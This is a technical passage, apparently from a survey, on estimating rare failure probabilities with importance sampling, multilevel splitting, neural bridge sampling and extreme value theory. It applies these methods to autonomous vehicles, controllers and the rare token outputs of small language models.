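| System, operated near its limits | Violations without scenarios | Violations with scenarios |
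|---|---|---|
| Boeing 747 | 82 | 0 |
| Two water tanks | 397 | 40 |

In exchange, the aircraft tracked its targets less accurately. Its typical error rose from 0.74 to 1.08 feet per second for speed and from 0.35 to 0.80 for climb rate. The tank controller tracked its target better, because using the recorded errors also corrected a systematic bias in its predictions.

Zieglmeier and colleagues regard the formula as overly conservative here, and much of the excess comes from d. The aircraft's limits apply to only 40 predicted values (two outputs over 20 steps), so the support rank is at most 40, and using 40 in place of d would give about 1,080 scenarios. This count does not strictly apply either, because the theorem assumes that scenarios affect only the constraints, while this controller also averages its tracking error over them.

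The evidence that the aircraft controller works with 50 scenarios is a 200-step test with no violations. If the steps were independent, the 95% upper limit on its violation probability under those test conditions would be 1.5% per step, by the rule of three. The paper's guarantee covers only errors drawn from the controller's stored record, which held 400 errors for the aircraft. In a separate run, the controller updated its record during flight, and a simulated wind disturbance made its predictions wrong until the record reflected the disturbance.

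## Can importance sampling make rare failures cheap to measure?

Most of the counts so far assume that failures appear at their natural rate. With importance sampling, an operator makes dangerous conditions more common in a simulator and then corrects the results for the change. This can cut the number of runs by a factor of thousands or more, but a badly chosen sampler can give a wrong answer that looks precise.

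The earlier simulator makes half of its deliveries icy when only 2% of real ones are. Its icy deliveries are 25 times too common, so each injury on ice counts as 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 of an injury. Its dry deliveries are about half as common as they should be, so each injury on a dry street counts as 0.98/0.5 = 1.96 injuries. Each of these factors is an importance weight, which is a scenario's real probability, P(x), divided by its probability under the sampler, Q(x).

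The correction works because the violation probability is

p = sum over failing x of P(x) = sum over failing x of Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)]

The second sum is an average over draws from Q in which a failure counts as its weight and a safe run counts as 0. The tester therefore draws n scenarios from Q and reports

estimate of p = (sum of the weights of the failing scenarios) / n

This estimate is unbiased as long as Q gives some probability to every scenario that can fail.

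If the robot injures someone in one in every 1,000 icy deliveries and never on dry streets, p is one in 50,000. Direct sampling needs about 5 million deliveries to estimate p with a relative error of 10%, while the icy simulator needs 200,000. If all the injuries happened on dry streets instead, the icy simulator would need nearly twice as many deliveries as direct sampling.

### The ideal sampler contains the answer

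Making every delivery icy would halve the 200,000 again. The best possible sampler would go further and draw only deliveries that end in an injury, in their natural proportions:

Q*(x) = P(x)/p for scenarios that fail, and 0 for all others

Every draw from Q* is a failure with weight P(x)/Q*(x) = p, so a single draw gives the exact answer and the variance is zero. But building this sampler requires already knowing which scenarios fail, and computing the weight requires p itself. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) use Q* as a target that a learned sampler should approach in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*.

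A sampler can fall well short of the ideal and still need far fewer draws than direct sampling. For example, if a failure is any draw above 5 from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then p is about 2.9 in ten million, and direct sampling needs about 350 million draws for a relative error of 10%.

Now draw from a normal distribution centred at 5. About half the draws are failures, and the weight of a draw x is the ratio of the two curves:

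w(x) = e^(12.5 − 5x)

A draw at 5 has a weight of about 3.7 in a million, and a draw at 6 has a weight of about 2.5 in a hundred million. To find the number of draws, let M be the average squared weight, with safe draws counted as 0. For a relative error r,

n = (M/p² − 1) / r²

Here M/p² is about 6.7, so a relative error of 10% takes about 570 draws, roughly 600,000 times fewer than direct sampling.

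### A second failure region

Suppose draws below −5 are failures too, which doubles p to 5.7 in ten million. The sampler centred at 5 produces a draw below −5 about once in 10²³ draws, so 570 draws will not contain one. The tester therefore reports 2.9 in ten million, half the true value, with an apparent relative error of 10%. A million draws would give the same wrong estimate and reduce the apparent error to 0.2%.

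No tester will ever see a draw below −5, but the estimate is still unbiased because such a draw would have a weight above 10¹⁶, enough to make up for all the tests without one.

| Failures | Sampler | Draws for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5 | Original distribution | 350 million |
| Above 5 | Centred at 5 | 570 |
| Above 5 or below −5 | Original distribution | 170 million |
| Above 5 or below −5 | Centred at 5 | 10²⁵ |
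| Above 5 or below −5 | Half centred at 5, half at −5 | 570 |

*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this result, in which the missed region can also be the more probable one. If the second region began at −4, the true p would be about 3.2 in 100,000, and the sampler centred at 5 would give an estimate more than 100 times too low. The relative error would again look fine, because the tester computes it from the same draws that missed the region.

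### Dominating points

The sampler centred at 5 works well for failures above 5 because none of them has a larger weight than a failure at exactly 5, which makes 5 a dominating point. When a scenario consists of several independent standard normal quantities, a dominating point is the most probable failure in its part of the space. A flat surface through that point, at right angles to the line from the centre, divides the space in two. Failures beyond the surface have weights no larger than the dominating point's, but failures on the near side can have enormous weights, so they need their own dominating points.

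A sampler that mixes normal distributions centred at all the dominating points stays efficient as failures become rarer. The strictest common standard is bounded relative error, under which the relative error for a fixed number of draws stays below some limit however small p becomes. The mixture in the example nearly meets this standard. Moving the two thresholds from 5 to 10 lowers p to about 1.5 in 10²³ and raises the number of draws needed from 570 to about 1,200. Arief and colleagues use a weaker standard, which they call an efficiency certificate. It requires that the number of draws grow no faster than a power of ln(1/p).

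Some failure regions are simple enough for a computer to find every dominating point. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) does this for failures defined by a neural network's output. A solver finds the most probable failure, excludes the half-space beyond that point, and repeats the search on what remains until no failures are left. Each search is a mixed-integer program, and the method assumes that the network is piecewise linear and that its inputs are normally distributed.

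Even so, the search can take too long. A year later, Bai and colleagues studied a small network that classifies handwritten digits, and finding the first 100 dominating points took a week of computing. They argue that a tester can often ignore the less probable points. In the normal example, a second failure region below −10 would add less than one part in 10¹⁶ to p. In practice, 570 draws would still give the right answer, but the formula for n would require more than 10¹⁹, because M includes the huge weight of a draw that will almost certainly never occur.

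Experiments by Bai and colleagues support this. In one, they estimated the chance that a ten-step random walk crosses a high threshold, a problem with ten dominating points. With 10,000 draws, a sampler that used only the most probable point gave 9.15 × 10⁻⁸, and one that used all ten gave 9.23 × 10⁻⁸ with a confidence interval twice as wide. They still consider it safer to include every point when feasible. Leaving some out is harmless only if the tester has found the most probable region, and with a black-box system the tester can't be sure of that.

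### Learning where to sample

A tester who does not know where the failures are can use the cross-entropy method, which moves the sampler towards them in stages:

1. Draw a batch of scenarios and rank them by how close they came to failure.
2. Treat the top share, say 10%, as if they were failures.
3. Refit the sampler to that top share, counting each scenario by its importance weight.
4. Repeat until the top share consists of real failures, then estimate p.

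For the normal distribution with failures above 5, the sampler starts centred at 0. The top 10% of draws lie above 1.28 and average 1.76, so the second batch is centred at 1.76. Ignoring random scatter, the next three centres are 3.32, 4.80 and 5.19. The fifth batch therefore contains many failures, even though a first batch of ordinary size would almost never contain one.

The method is limited by the family of distributions it fits. If there are two failure regions, a single normal distribution either covers only one or spreads thinly over both. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) tested the method on a two-dimensional problem with two dominating points and failure probabilities as low as about 10⁻²⁴. With a single normal distribution, the estimates were about 50% too low, even though the apparent relative error was mostly below 5%. With a mixture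 of two normal distributions, the method performed well. Multilevel splitting, which estimates a rare probability in stages, gave estimates 30% to 40% too low.

### An upper limit that allows for missed failures

Arief and colleagues respond by estimating an upper limit on p instead of p itself. They assume that making a scenario more extreme in every respect never turns a failure into a safe run. If a car stops safely behind one that brakes moderately, it would also stop safely behind one that brakes more gently at every moment. Each safe run in a first batch of simulations therefore shows that every milder scenario is also safe. The tester treats all remaining scenarios as failures, so this region must contain every real failure.

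That region has a jagged edge and far too many dominating points, so the tester uses a neural network to draw a smoother boundary. The tester then shifts the boundary outwards until every scenario the network labels safe is also among the cleared scenarios. A solver finds the dominating points of the new region, and importance sampling estimates its probability. A poor network makes the upper limit too high, but it cannot cause the estimate to miss a failure region.

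In a simulated driving test, an automated car followed another car for 60 seconds while the leading driver changed acceleration at random every four seconds. In one setting, the jagged region had 5,644 dominating points and the smoothed one had 42. Direct sampling produced no crashes in 10,000 runs. Arief and colleagues say their method would need about 1,000 runs and 400 seconds of computing to check whether the crash probability was below 10⁻⁸, while direct sampling would take 3.7 months. Their relative error of about 1% applies to the computed upper limit, which may be well above the true crash probability.

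The guarantee depends on the assumption about extreme scenarios, which the driving task does not quite meet, according to the paper. The assumption would often fail for a delivery robot. For example, the robot may hit a pedestrian who steps out a little late but miss one who steps out much later and passes safely behind it.

### Weights over many steps

In most simulations, random events happen throughout the episode, so the weight of an episode is the product of the weights at every step. A product of many factors can vary enormously.

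Suppose an event has a 50% chance at each step and the sampler raises it to 65%. The weight of a step is 0.77 if the event happens and 1.43 if it does not, and the average squared weight is about 1.1. If the steps are independent, the average squared weight after 100 steps is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000. This means it takes roughly 14,000 of these episodes to estimate an ordinary average as precisely as one episode sampled directly. With 200 steps, it takes about 190 million.

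An estimate of p uses only the weights of failing episodes, and a good sampler keeps those weights small and similar. A poor sampler produces many failures of a kind that would almost never happen. This happened in Innes and Ramamoorthy's automatic braking test, a simulation of 100 time steps in which a car has to brake when the car ahead stops abruptly at the end of the road. A simple hand-made sampler caused a crash in 77 of 100 runs and gave an estimate of 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸. The standard error was only 18% of the estimate, but with 1,000 runs the estimate was 18,000 times higher.

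Innes and Ramamoorthy then used the cross-entropy method to learn a sampler whose chance of missing the obstacle depends on the distance to it. This sampler caused fewer crashes, 52 in 100 runs, but they were far more probable, and the estimate of p was 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵. During training, they raised each weight to a power between 0 and 1 so that a few runs with the largest weights would not determine the fit. They used the full weights for the final estimate, but its standard error was 76% of its value, so even the better sampler gave only the rough size of p.

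A common safeguard, defensive importance sampling, takes some of the draws from the original distribution. If 10% of whole episodes come from there, no weight can exceed 10. Innes and Ramamoorthy point out that limiting the weight at each step separately does not limit the product of the weights. Even with whole episodes, the safeguard rarely reveals a missed region in a small test. In the normal example, 57 of the 570 draws would come from the original distribution, and almost certainly none would be a failure.

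### Treating the environment as an adversary

A tester can keep importance weights from multiplying by changing only how an episode begins. Uesato and colleagues did this in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) for simulated driving and humanoid control. They trained a neural network to predict, from the starting conditions, how likely an agent was to fail. The finished agent failed too rarely to provide examples, so they used failures of weaker versions from earlier in its training. They reported that the method found failures and estimated their rate in minutes to hours, whereas direct sampling took days.

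If a starting condition leads to failure with probability f, the best sampler of this kind draws it in proportion to its real probability times √f. It therefore boosts a condition with a 1% chance of failure ten times as much as one with a 0.01% chance. The method works only if the finished agent fails under much the same conditions as its predecessors. If training removed the old failures and introduced a new kind, a sampler guided by the network would test the conditions that cause the new failures less often than they really occur.

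Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, object that changing only the start of an episode ignores everything that happens later. Their method, Accelerated Policy Evaluation, leaves the tested policy unchanged and trains an adversary that controls part of the environment at every step, such as the other cars or the noise in the controls. The tester must know how likely each of the adversary's actions would be in reality, but doesn't need to know the simulator's physics, because it affects P and Q equally and cancels out of the weight.

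The program keeps a running estimate of v, the chance of eventual failure from the current situation. It then sets

adversary's probability of an event = real probability × (v after the event) / (v before it)

Suppose the robot has a one in 1,000 chance of injuring someone, and there is a 1% chance that a pedestrian steps out, which would raise the chance of injury to 5%. The adversary makes the pedestrian step out with probability 0.01 × 0.05/0.001, or 50%. The weight of that step is 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, which equals v, the chance of injury, before the event divided by v after it. If the values of v are exact, these ratios multiply to v at the start, which is p, in every episode that ends in failure. The weights of failing episodes then don't vary with episode length, and this is the zero-variance sampler. The program starts with rough values of v and improves them after each step.

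In a small grid world where an agent had to reach a goal without touching moving lava, the probability of failure was about 0.4%. Accelerated Policy Evaluation converged after 552 episodes on average, and direct sampling took 19,306. Xu and colleagues also tested a car turning left across the path of another vehicle, where the chance of a crash was 1.7 in a million. Their method needed about 1,000 episodes, which they compare with 1.76 million for direct sampling.

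That comparison is too favourable to the new method. The 1.76 million is the number of direct episodes needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash. The new method's typical error over five runs was 3.1 in a million, larger than the probability it was estimating. Direct sampling would reach the same accuracy with about 180,000 episodes, so the new method reduces the number of episodes by closer to 180-fold. On a third task, landing a simulated spacecraft, failures were common enough for direct sampling to work, and its error was about a third of the new method's, according to the published figures.

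A version of the cross-entropy method caused more crashes than Accelerated Policy Evaluation in the left-turn test but returned estimates close to 0. Xu and colleagues suspect that its adversary concentrated on only some of the ways to crash.

### Learning several adversaries at once

Corso and colleagues train the adversary with a form of policy gradient. The update scales each failing episode's contribution by its importance weight, so that the adversary learns to produce failures in their natural proportions rather than repeating the surest way to cause one, as an ordinary adversary would.

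They tested a controller that balances a pendulum for 20 steps while random forces push it. The pendulum can fall left or right. The table shows results for forces that vary continuously. Each error is the average over ten repetitions of a 50,000-episode estimate. The true failure probability was about two in 100,000.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 103% |
| Cross-entropy method, one sampler | 52% |
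| Policy gradient, one sampler | 51% |
| Policy gradient, two samplers | 10% |

A single sampler tended to find only one direction of fall and to underestimate the probability by about half. The policy-gradient estimates were all close to that wrong value, with a spread of only two percentage points, so repeating the test would not have revealed the mistake. Direct sampling would need several million episodes to match the accuracy of two samplers, each specialized in one direction.

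The true value in this experiment was estimated from 5 million direct episodes, which contained only about 100 failures, so it has a relative error of about 10%. The test cannot show whether the best method was more accurate than that. Corso and colleagues also report that their algorithms failed in early trials where the adversary had to control many quantities at once, as it would on a busy street.

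Feng and colleagues applied the approach to a physical car in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). Their simulated drivers behave normally most of the time and turn aggressive only at moments when a crash is possible. All the remaining steps have a weight of 1, which limits how much the weights can compound. Training also skips the uneventful moments so that they don't obscure the rare dangerous ones. The team drove a real automated car on test tracks among simulated traffic and reported that this was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic.

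### What the tester has to know

All these methods require a simulator whose random events the tester can control, and knowledge of how probable those events are in reality. An operator testing on an ordinary street can't make pedestrians step out more often, and even if they could, they wouldn't know the probabilities needed to weight the results.

Corso, Xu and Arief chose the real probabilities in their experiments, but Innes and Ramamoorthy had to estimate theirs from photographs of traffic. Their model uses features such as a vehicle's type, its position and how much of it is hidden to predict whether a detector will miss it. They note that the model leaves out weather, time of day and reflections from the road.

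Any error in these probabilities carries over to the estimate and multiplies over many steps, as the weights do. If the detector misses 2% of images instead of the assumed 1%, and the misses are independent, a run of 20 misses is about a million times more likely than the model implies. Running more simulations would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong probability.

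## How can a rare failure be estimated in stages, in simulators and in language models?

Importance sampling requires a distribution that produces failures often and whose probabilities the tester can calculate. Multilevel splitting needs no such distribution. It starts with ordinary simulated runs and moves them towards failure in stages, using the near misses at each stage to generate nearer ones. It relies on writing a small probability as a product of larger ones:

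p = P(reach level 1) × P(reach level 2, given level 1) × … × P(fail, given the last level)

Nine factors of 10% multiply to one in a billion, and a few hundred runs are enough to estimate a 10% probability fairly well.

*Central Limit Theorem for Adaptative Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (2015) dates splitting to the 1950s, and adaptive versions, which choose their levels as they run, appeared in the 2000s. The adaptive method is called both subset simulation and adaptive multilevel splitting, as *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) notes.

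### From ordinary deliveries to injuries

Suppose a simulator turns a list of random inputs, such as when a pedestrian steps out and how slippery the road is, into a delivery. For simplicity, treat any contact with a person as an injury. The program then works as follows:

1. Simulate 1,000 deliveries and score each by how close the robot came to a person.
2. Set the first level at the distance reached by the closest 100, say 80 centimetres. The surviving fraction is 0.1.
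3. Discard the other 900 deliveries and replace them with copies of the survivors.
4. Perturb the copies. The program changes a delivery's random inputs slightly, reruns the simulator, and rejects the change if the robot now stays more than 80 centimetres away. It also rejects some changes that make the inputs less probable, so that the population keeps its natural proportions.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new population until the level reaches contact, then multiply the surviving fractions.

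Step 4 is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, which samples from a distribution by taking many small random steps.

For the normal distribution in the previous section, where values above 5 are failures, the levels would be about 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75. About 29% of the last population would be failures, so the estimate would be 0.1⁶ × 0.29, or 2.9 in ten million.

*Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset, 2014) proves that the estimate is unbiased no matter how many runs the program discards at each stage. The proof assumes that the replacements are drawn exactly from the distribution of runs beyond the current level. Slightly perturbing copies of runs can only approximate such draws.

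### What a one-in-a-billion estimate costs

If a stage starts with N runs and a fraction s survives, the squared relative error of that stage is (1 − s)/(sN). For s = 0.1 and N = 1,000, that is 0.009. Over nine levels the squared errors add up to 0.081, so the estimate has a relative error of about 28%. Direct sampling would need about 12 billion runs for the same accuracy.

The program simulates far more than 1,000 deliveries, because it has to rerun the simulator for every attempted perturbation. If it attempts ten changes to every delivery after each of the first eight levels, the total is

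1,000 × (1 + 8 × 10) = 81,000 simulations

This is still about 150,000 times fewer than direct sampling requires. Reaching a relative error of 10% would take 8,100 deliveries in the population and about 656,000 simulations.

The number of simulations needed grows slowly as failures become rarer. Reaching a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ instead of 10⁻⁹ would take eighteen stages instead of nine. The squared error would also double, so the same accuracy would take about four times as many simulations, whereas direct sampling would take a billion times as many.

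A well-placed importance sampler needs fewer draws than splitting. In the normal example, it needed 570 draws for a relative error of 10%, while splitting with ten perturbations per stage would need about 345,000. But splitting doesn't require the tester to find the failures beforehand or to choose a family of distributions that fits them.

### When the population goes the wrong way

The 28% figure assumes that the perturbations make the copies independent. If the program rejected every change, the 1,000 deliveries would include only 100 different ones after the first level, ten after the second and one after the third, and the program could go no further. More often the copies change a little but stay similar, which statisticians call poor mixing. The population then contains less information than 1,000 independent deliveries would.

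Splitting also depends on a score that leads towards failure. Suppose the robot can cause an injury by stopping on an empty crossing and forcing a bus to brake. The robot may never come near a pedestrian during such a delivery, so a program that scores deliveries by how close the robot comes to pedestrians may discard it at the first level. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (2017) uses the shape of the score function to construct counterexamples to the method.

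Separate failure regions make a single estimate unreliable even with a good score. Suppose most injuries happen on ice, but only one delivery in 10,000 is icy, and small perturbations never change the weather. About 90% of tests that start with 1,000 deliveries will include no icy ones and will estimate the injury rate for dry streets only. In the rest, even one icy delivery makes up one in 1,000 of the starting sample instead of one in 10,000, so those tests will tend to overestimate p. The average over many tests could still be correct, as with an importance sampler that misses a region, but a tester usually runs only one.

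### Neural bridge sampling

Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, change splitting mainly to improve mixing. They replace the hard levels with a gradual penalty, so that each stage samples runs in proportion to

real probability × e^(−β × distance from failure)

Failures have a distance of 0, so they keep their full weight. At β = 2 per metre, a delivery that missed a person by one metre keeps 14% of its weight, and at β = 10 it keeps 0.005%. The program raises β from 0 in stages until at least a preset share of the population fails.

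With a gradual penalty, the program can use the gradient of the score to find changes to the inputs that bring a run closer to failure. A run can also pass through safer conditions between failure regions, which is impossible with a hard level, although such passages become less likely as β rises.

At each stage, a neural network also learns a change of coordinates that makes the current population look like a standard normal distribution. Perturbations that get stuck in a narrow, curved failure region can move more freely in the new coordinates. They also make successive populations overlap more. The method estimates the ratio between two stages from the runs of both, and the estimate is poor when the populations overlap little.

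On each task, Sinha and colleagues gave every method the same number of simulations, between 71,000 and 111,000. The table shows the typical relative error over ten trials. For the two racing programs, this error includes only the scatter between trials.

| Task | True p, per million | Direct sampling | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-variable test function | 3.6 | 109% | 13% | 7% |
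| Car climbing a hill | 16 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket landing, stronger thrusters | 23 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket landing, weaker thrusters | 240 | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Racing program AttentionAgent | about 25 | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing program WorldModel | about 9.5 | 98% | 90% | 35% |

The failure region in the hill-climbing task was thin and sharply curved, and Sinha and colleagues attribute splitting's poor result to bad mixing. They report that splitting did worse than direct sampling, but this may be luck. With 101,000 simulations, direct sampling should have a relative error of about 79%, so the 49% in these ten trials was unusually low. Splitting probably gained nothing here, despite its extra complexity. Without the learned coordinates, the new method's error was 62%, so the coordinates account for much of the improvement.

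The hill-climbing controller was a neural network. Other researchers had formally verified that it would score at least 90 points from a range of starting positions if the car began at rest. When Sinha and colleagues gave the car a small random starting speed, the controller scored below 90 in 16 runs per million.

In the rocket task, 100 random numbers described the wind, and a landing more than 15 metres from the centre of the pad counted as a failure. The engineers' limit was ten failures per million. Both rockets failed more often than that, but only neural bridge sampling could show this with confidence for the rocket with stronger thrusters.

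The two racing programs had similar average scores (903 and 899), but one was about 2.6 times as likely to have a disastrous race. That ratio comes from 2 million direct simulations per program, which would have contained only about 50 and 19 failures. The racing simulator could not provide gradients, so Sinha and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the score and used that model's gradients.

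None of this corrects a misleading score. If the score ignores buses, its gradient will not lead towards accidents involving them.

### Rare outputs of a language model

Language models pose a similar problem, but there is no obvious way to make a small change to their inputs. A language model reads a string of tokens (words or word fragments) and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Wu and Hilton feed a small model random strings and estimate how often a particular token gets the highest logit. The model always outputs the token with the highest logit, so the only randomness is in the input.

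They used models with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of input, including hexadecimal characters, English words and Python code. They drew the random tokens in each string independently, so most of the inputs were gibberish. To obtain the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion strings of each kind, then chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could use about 65,000 model runs. With that many runs, direct sampling would find even the most common target less than once on average.

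Two of their methods are importance samplers that search for inputs leading to the target:

- Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) calculates how much each possible input token would raise the target's logit on average, and draws helpful tokens more often. It treats every position separately, so it can miss a target that appears only when, say, the last two tokens match.
- Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) takes a random walk through whole strings. It replaces one token at a time and favours strings that give the target a high logit, so it can find combinations of tokens that work together.

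Both methods fail if they never find a string that produces the target. Wu and Hilton's extreme example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input with a given hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

### Recombining activations

Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) avoids the search by using activations, the numbers a model computes internally, from just before the model converts them into logits. The method runs the model on 65,536 strings, records the activation for each, and rescales the activations so their components are uncorrelated. It then splits each activation into a part along one chosen direction and a remainder. Pairing every part with every remainder gives 65,536², or about 4.3 billion, synthetic activations. The estimate is the share of them that would produce the target,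 which a program can compute by sorting, without checking every pair.

Suppose the target appears only when the part and the remainder both take extreme values, each of which occurs in one string in 30,000. If the two are independent, the target appears in about one string in 900 million. The sample will contain about two extreme parts and two extreme remainders, probably from four different strings, in which case no string in the sample produced the target. Pairing every part with every remainder gives 4.3 billion synthetic activations, of which four or five produce the target, which is close to the correct rate.

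Rescaling makes the parts uncorrelated but not necessarily independent. The true probability would be one in 30,000 if the extreme values always occurred in the same strings, and 0 if they never did. Pairing also helps less when one part affects the target much more than the other does. If the target depends on one part alone, pairing is no better than direct sampling. Wu and Hilton therefore choose the direction of the smallest activation that produces the target.

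The table gives each method's average Itakura–Saito loss (lower is better), the score from the first section that depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate. The first row shows the lowest loss possible when every target gets the same estimate.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
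| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

An estimate scores 1.48 if it is about four times too low or 11 times too high, so even the best method is only roughly accurate. QLD improved with many more samples, but its loss levelled off above that of the search methods, so its main problem is the independence assumption.

These figures overstate how well the search methods would work in practice. The methods' raw estimates were often 0, and to score such estimates, Wu and Hilton adjusted them with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of the other targets. A tester who needed the method would not know those probabilities.

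### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply multilevel splitting to the same models and inputs. They perturb activations instead of text because activations can vary by arbitrarily small amounts. The score is the target token's logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens, so the model outputs the target once the score reaches 0.

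The population has 2,000 activations, and about 40% survive each stage, so a one-in-a-billion target takes about 23 stages. The method tries 900 perturbations per activation at each stage, for a total of about 41 million score calculations. Each calculation involves only the last step of the model, but the method still took 300 to 400 times as long as QLD for each target, and three to seven times as long as the search methods.

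The program needs a probability distribution over activations to decide which perturbations are plausible. Parulekar and Liu model each rescaled component with a Student t distribution, which is heavy-tailed. This method also assumes independence, in this case between the components.

The choice of distribution had a large effect on hexadecimal inputs, the hardest kind. Parulekar and Liu tested 12 targets with the two-layer model. Their chosen distribution produced one estimate that was at least 1,000 times too low, a normal distribution produced 11, and a version that let extreme values occur together produced none.

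Repeating the whole procedure five times per target gave nearly the same estimate each time. Differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variation in error, and differences between targets accounted for the rest. A larger population would therefore not help much, and a tester who judged accuracy by how closely repeated runs agreed would be far too confident.

### Why the ranking reverses

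Parulekar and Liu also propose a loss that stays finite when the estimate is 0. For a true probability p and an estimate q, it is

p^(α−2) × the integral from p to q of (t − p)/(t + ε)^α dt

The integral adds up the error between the estimate and the truth, with more weight on the part near 0 when α is larger. The small constant ε prevents division by 0. Setting α to 2 and ε to 0 gives the Itakura–Saito loss, while α = 1.5 penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally. The table shows the penalties when ε is negligible.

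| Estimate | α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 |

Without the adjustment that relied on known answers, the order of the methods changed completely. These are the average losses:

| Method | α = 1.5, 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | α = 2, 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
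|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 | 8 | 2,017 | 857 |
| Splitting | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |

The search methods had been the best but are now far behind because so many of their estimates are 0. The size of the gap depends partly on ε. At α = 1.5 and the ε used here, the penalty for an estimate of 0 is about 30 for a one-in-a-billion target and about 3,400 for a one-in-100,000 target. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in QLD's published code, which improved QLD's results.

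Splitting has the lowest loss when overestimates and underestimates count equally, though only narrowly for the two-layer model. QLD has the lowest loss when underestimates count for more. QLD's estimates are mostly too high, while splitting's are closer to the truth on average but more scattered, and a few are far too low. For example, suppose one method is always 100 times too high, and another is exact for nine targets out of ten but 1,000 times too low for the tenth. At α = 1.5, which weights both kinds of error equally, their average losses are 16 and 6. At α = 2, which penalizes underestimates more, their average losses are 3.6 and 99.

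Someone checking for a catastrophic output might therefore prefer QLD, as Parulekar and Liu suggest. Although QLD tends to overestimate, it can also underestimate. On hexadecimal inputs to the two-layer model, its average loss at α = 2 was about 14,600. Overestimates cannot produce a loss that large, so at least one of its estimates must have been more than 10,000 times too low.

The advantage of splitting at α = 1.5 is also less certain than the averages suggest. A target with a true probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion strings, so the estimate used as ground truth has a relative error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the targets with the fewest occurrences, splitting no longer beat QLD in every model. It still outperformed QLD when they gave the rarest remaining targets more weight.

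### From one token to a harmful action

These experiments are a long way from estimating how often a large model would do something dangerous. The largest model had four layers, and Parulekar and Liu say that nobody has tested whether their method works at modern scale. The experiments also consider only single tokens, and a developer could block a dangerous one. Wu and Hilton worry about long outputs or a series of actions in the world, such as forming a plan and carrying it out. Splitting on the activation behind one token does not cover these, because each token the model produces becomes part of the input for the next.

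A harmful action also needs a definition that a program can check billions of times. Wu and Hilton suggest having another model judge the output. But if that judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, the measured rate will be about one in 10,000 even if the model never does harm. In both papers, estimates were checked against the true rate, but doing the same for harmful actions would require billions of long outputs from a large model.

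The activations that splitting finds may not correspond to any text. Parulekar and Liu therefore describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence to be combined with tests on real inputs, not as certified limits.

Parulekar and Liu describe a 2026 method by Angell and colleagues that estimates how often a model's complete answers to one fixed prompt are harmful. The method alters the model's activations to make harmful answers common, then uses importance weights to correct for the change. It needs far fewer samples than direct sampling, but it covers only one prompt at a time, so a developer would still have to know which prompts people will send.

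## Can extreme value theory predict losses beyond the worst one observed?

Importance sampling and splitting need a simulator in which the tester can produce failures. An operator who has only a record of past deliveries can still measure how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger, and assume that the pattern continues beyond the worst loss so far. Extreme value theory, which researchers in finance and meteorology use for the same purpose, gives a mathematical reason to expect a particular pattern.

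### The shape of a tail

The robot's costs of 0, 5, 10 and 100 are too coarse for this method, so suppose the operator instead records the damage bill for each delivery, in hundreds of dollars. The operator picks a high threshold u and keeps only the deliveries that cost more than u. A delivery's excess is its cost minus u.

The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, from the 1970s, does for excesses roughly what the central limit theorem does for averages. As u rises towards the highest possible cost, the distribution of excesses approaches a generalized Pareto distribution, in which the share of excesses larger than y is

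(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess. The shape ξ determines how quickly larger excesses become rare:

- If ξ is negative, costs have a maximum at u + σ/|ξ|. With σ = 1 and ξ = −0.2, no delivery can cost more than u + 5.
- If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), an exponential tail. Each further σ divides the share by about 2.7.
- If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and shrinks like a power of y. The variance is infinite once ξ reaches 0.5, and so is CVaR once ξ reaches 1.

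The theorem applies only if the highest cost in a sample, after suitable shifting and rescaling, settles into a fixed distribution as the sample grows. Most textbook continuous distributions meet this condition. The robot's original costs do not, because the highest cost in a large sample is almost always exactly 100.

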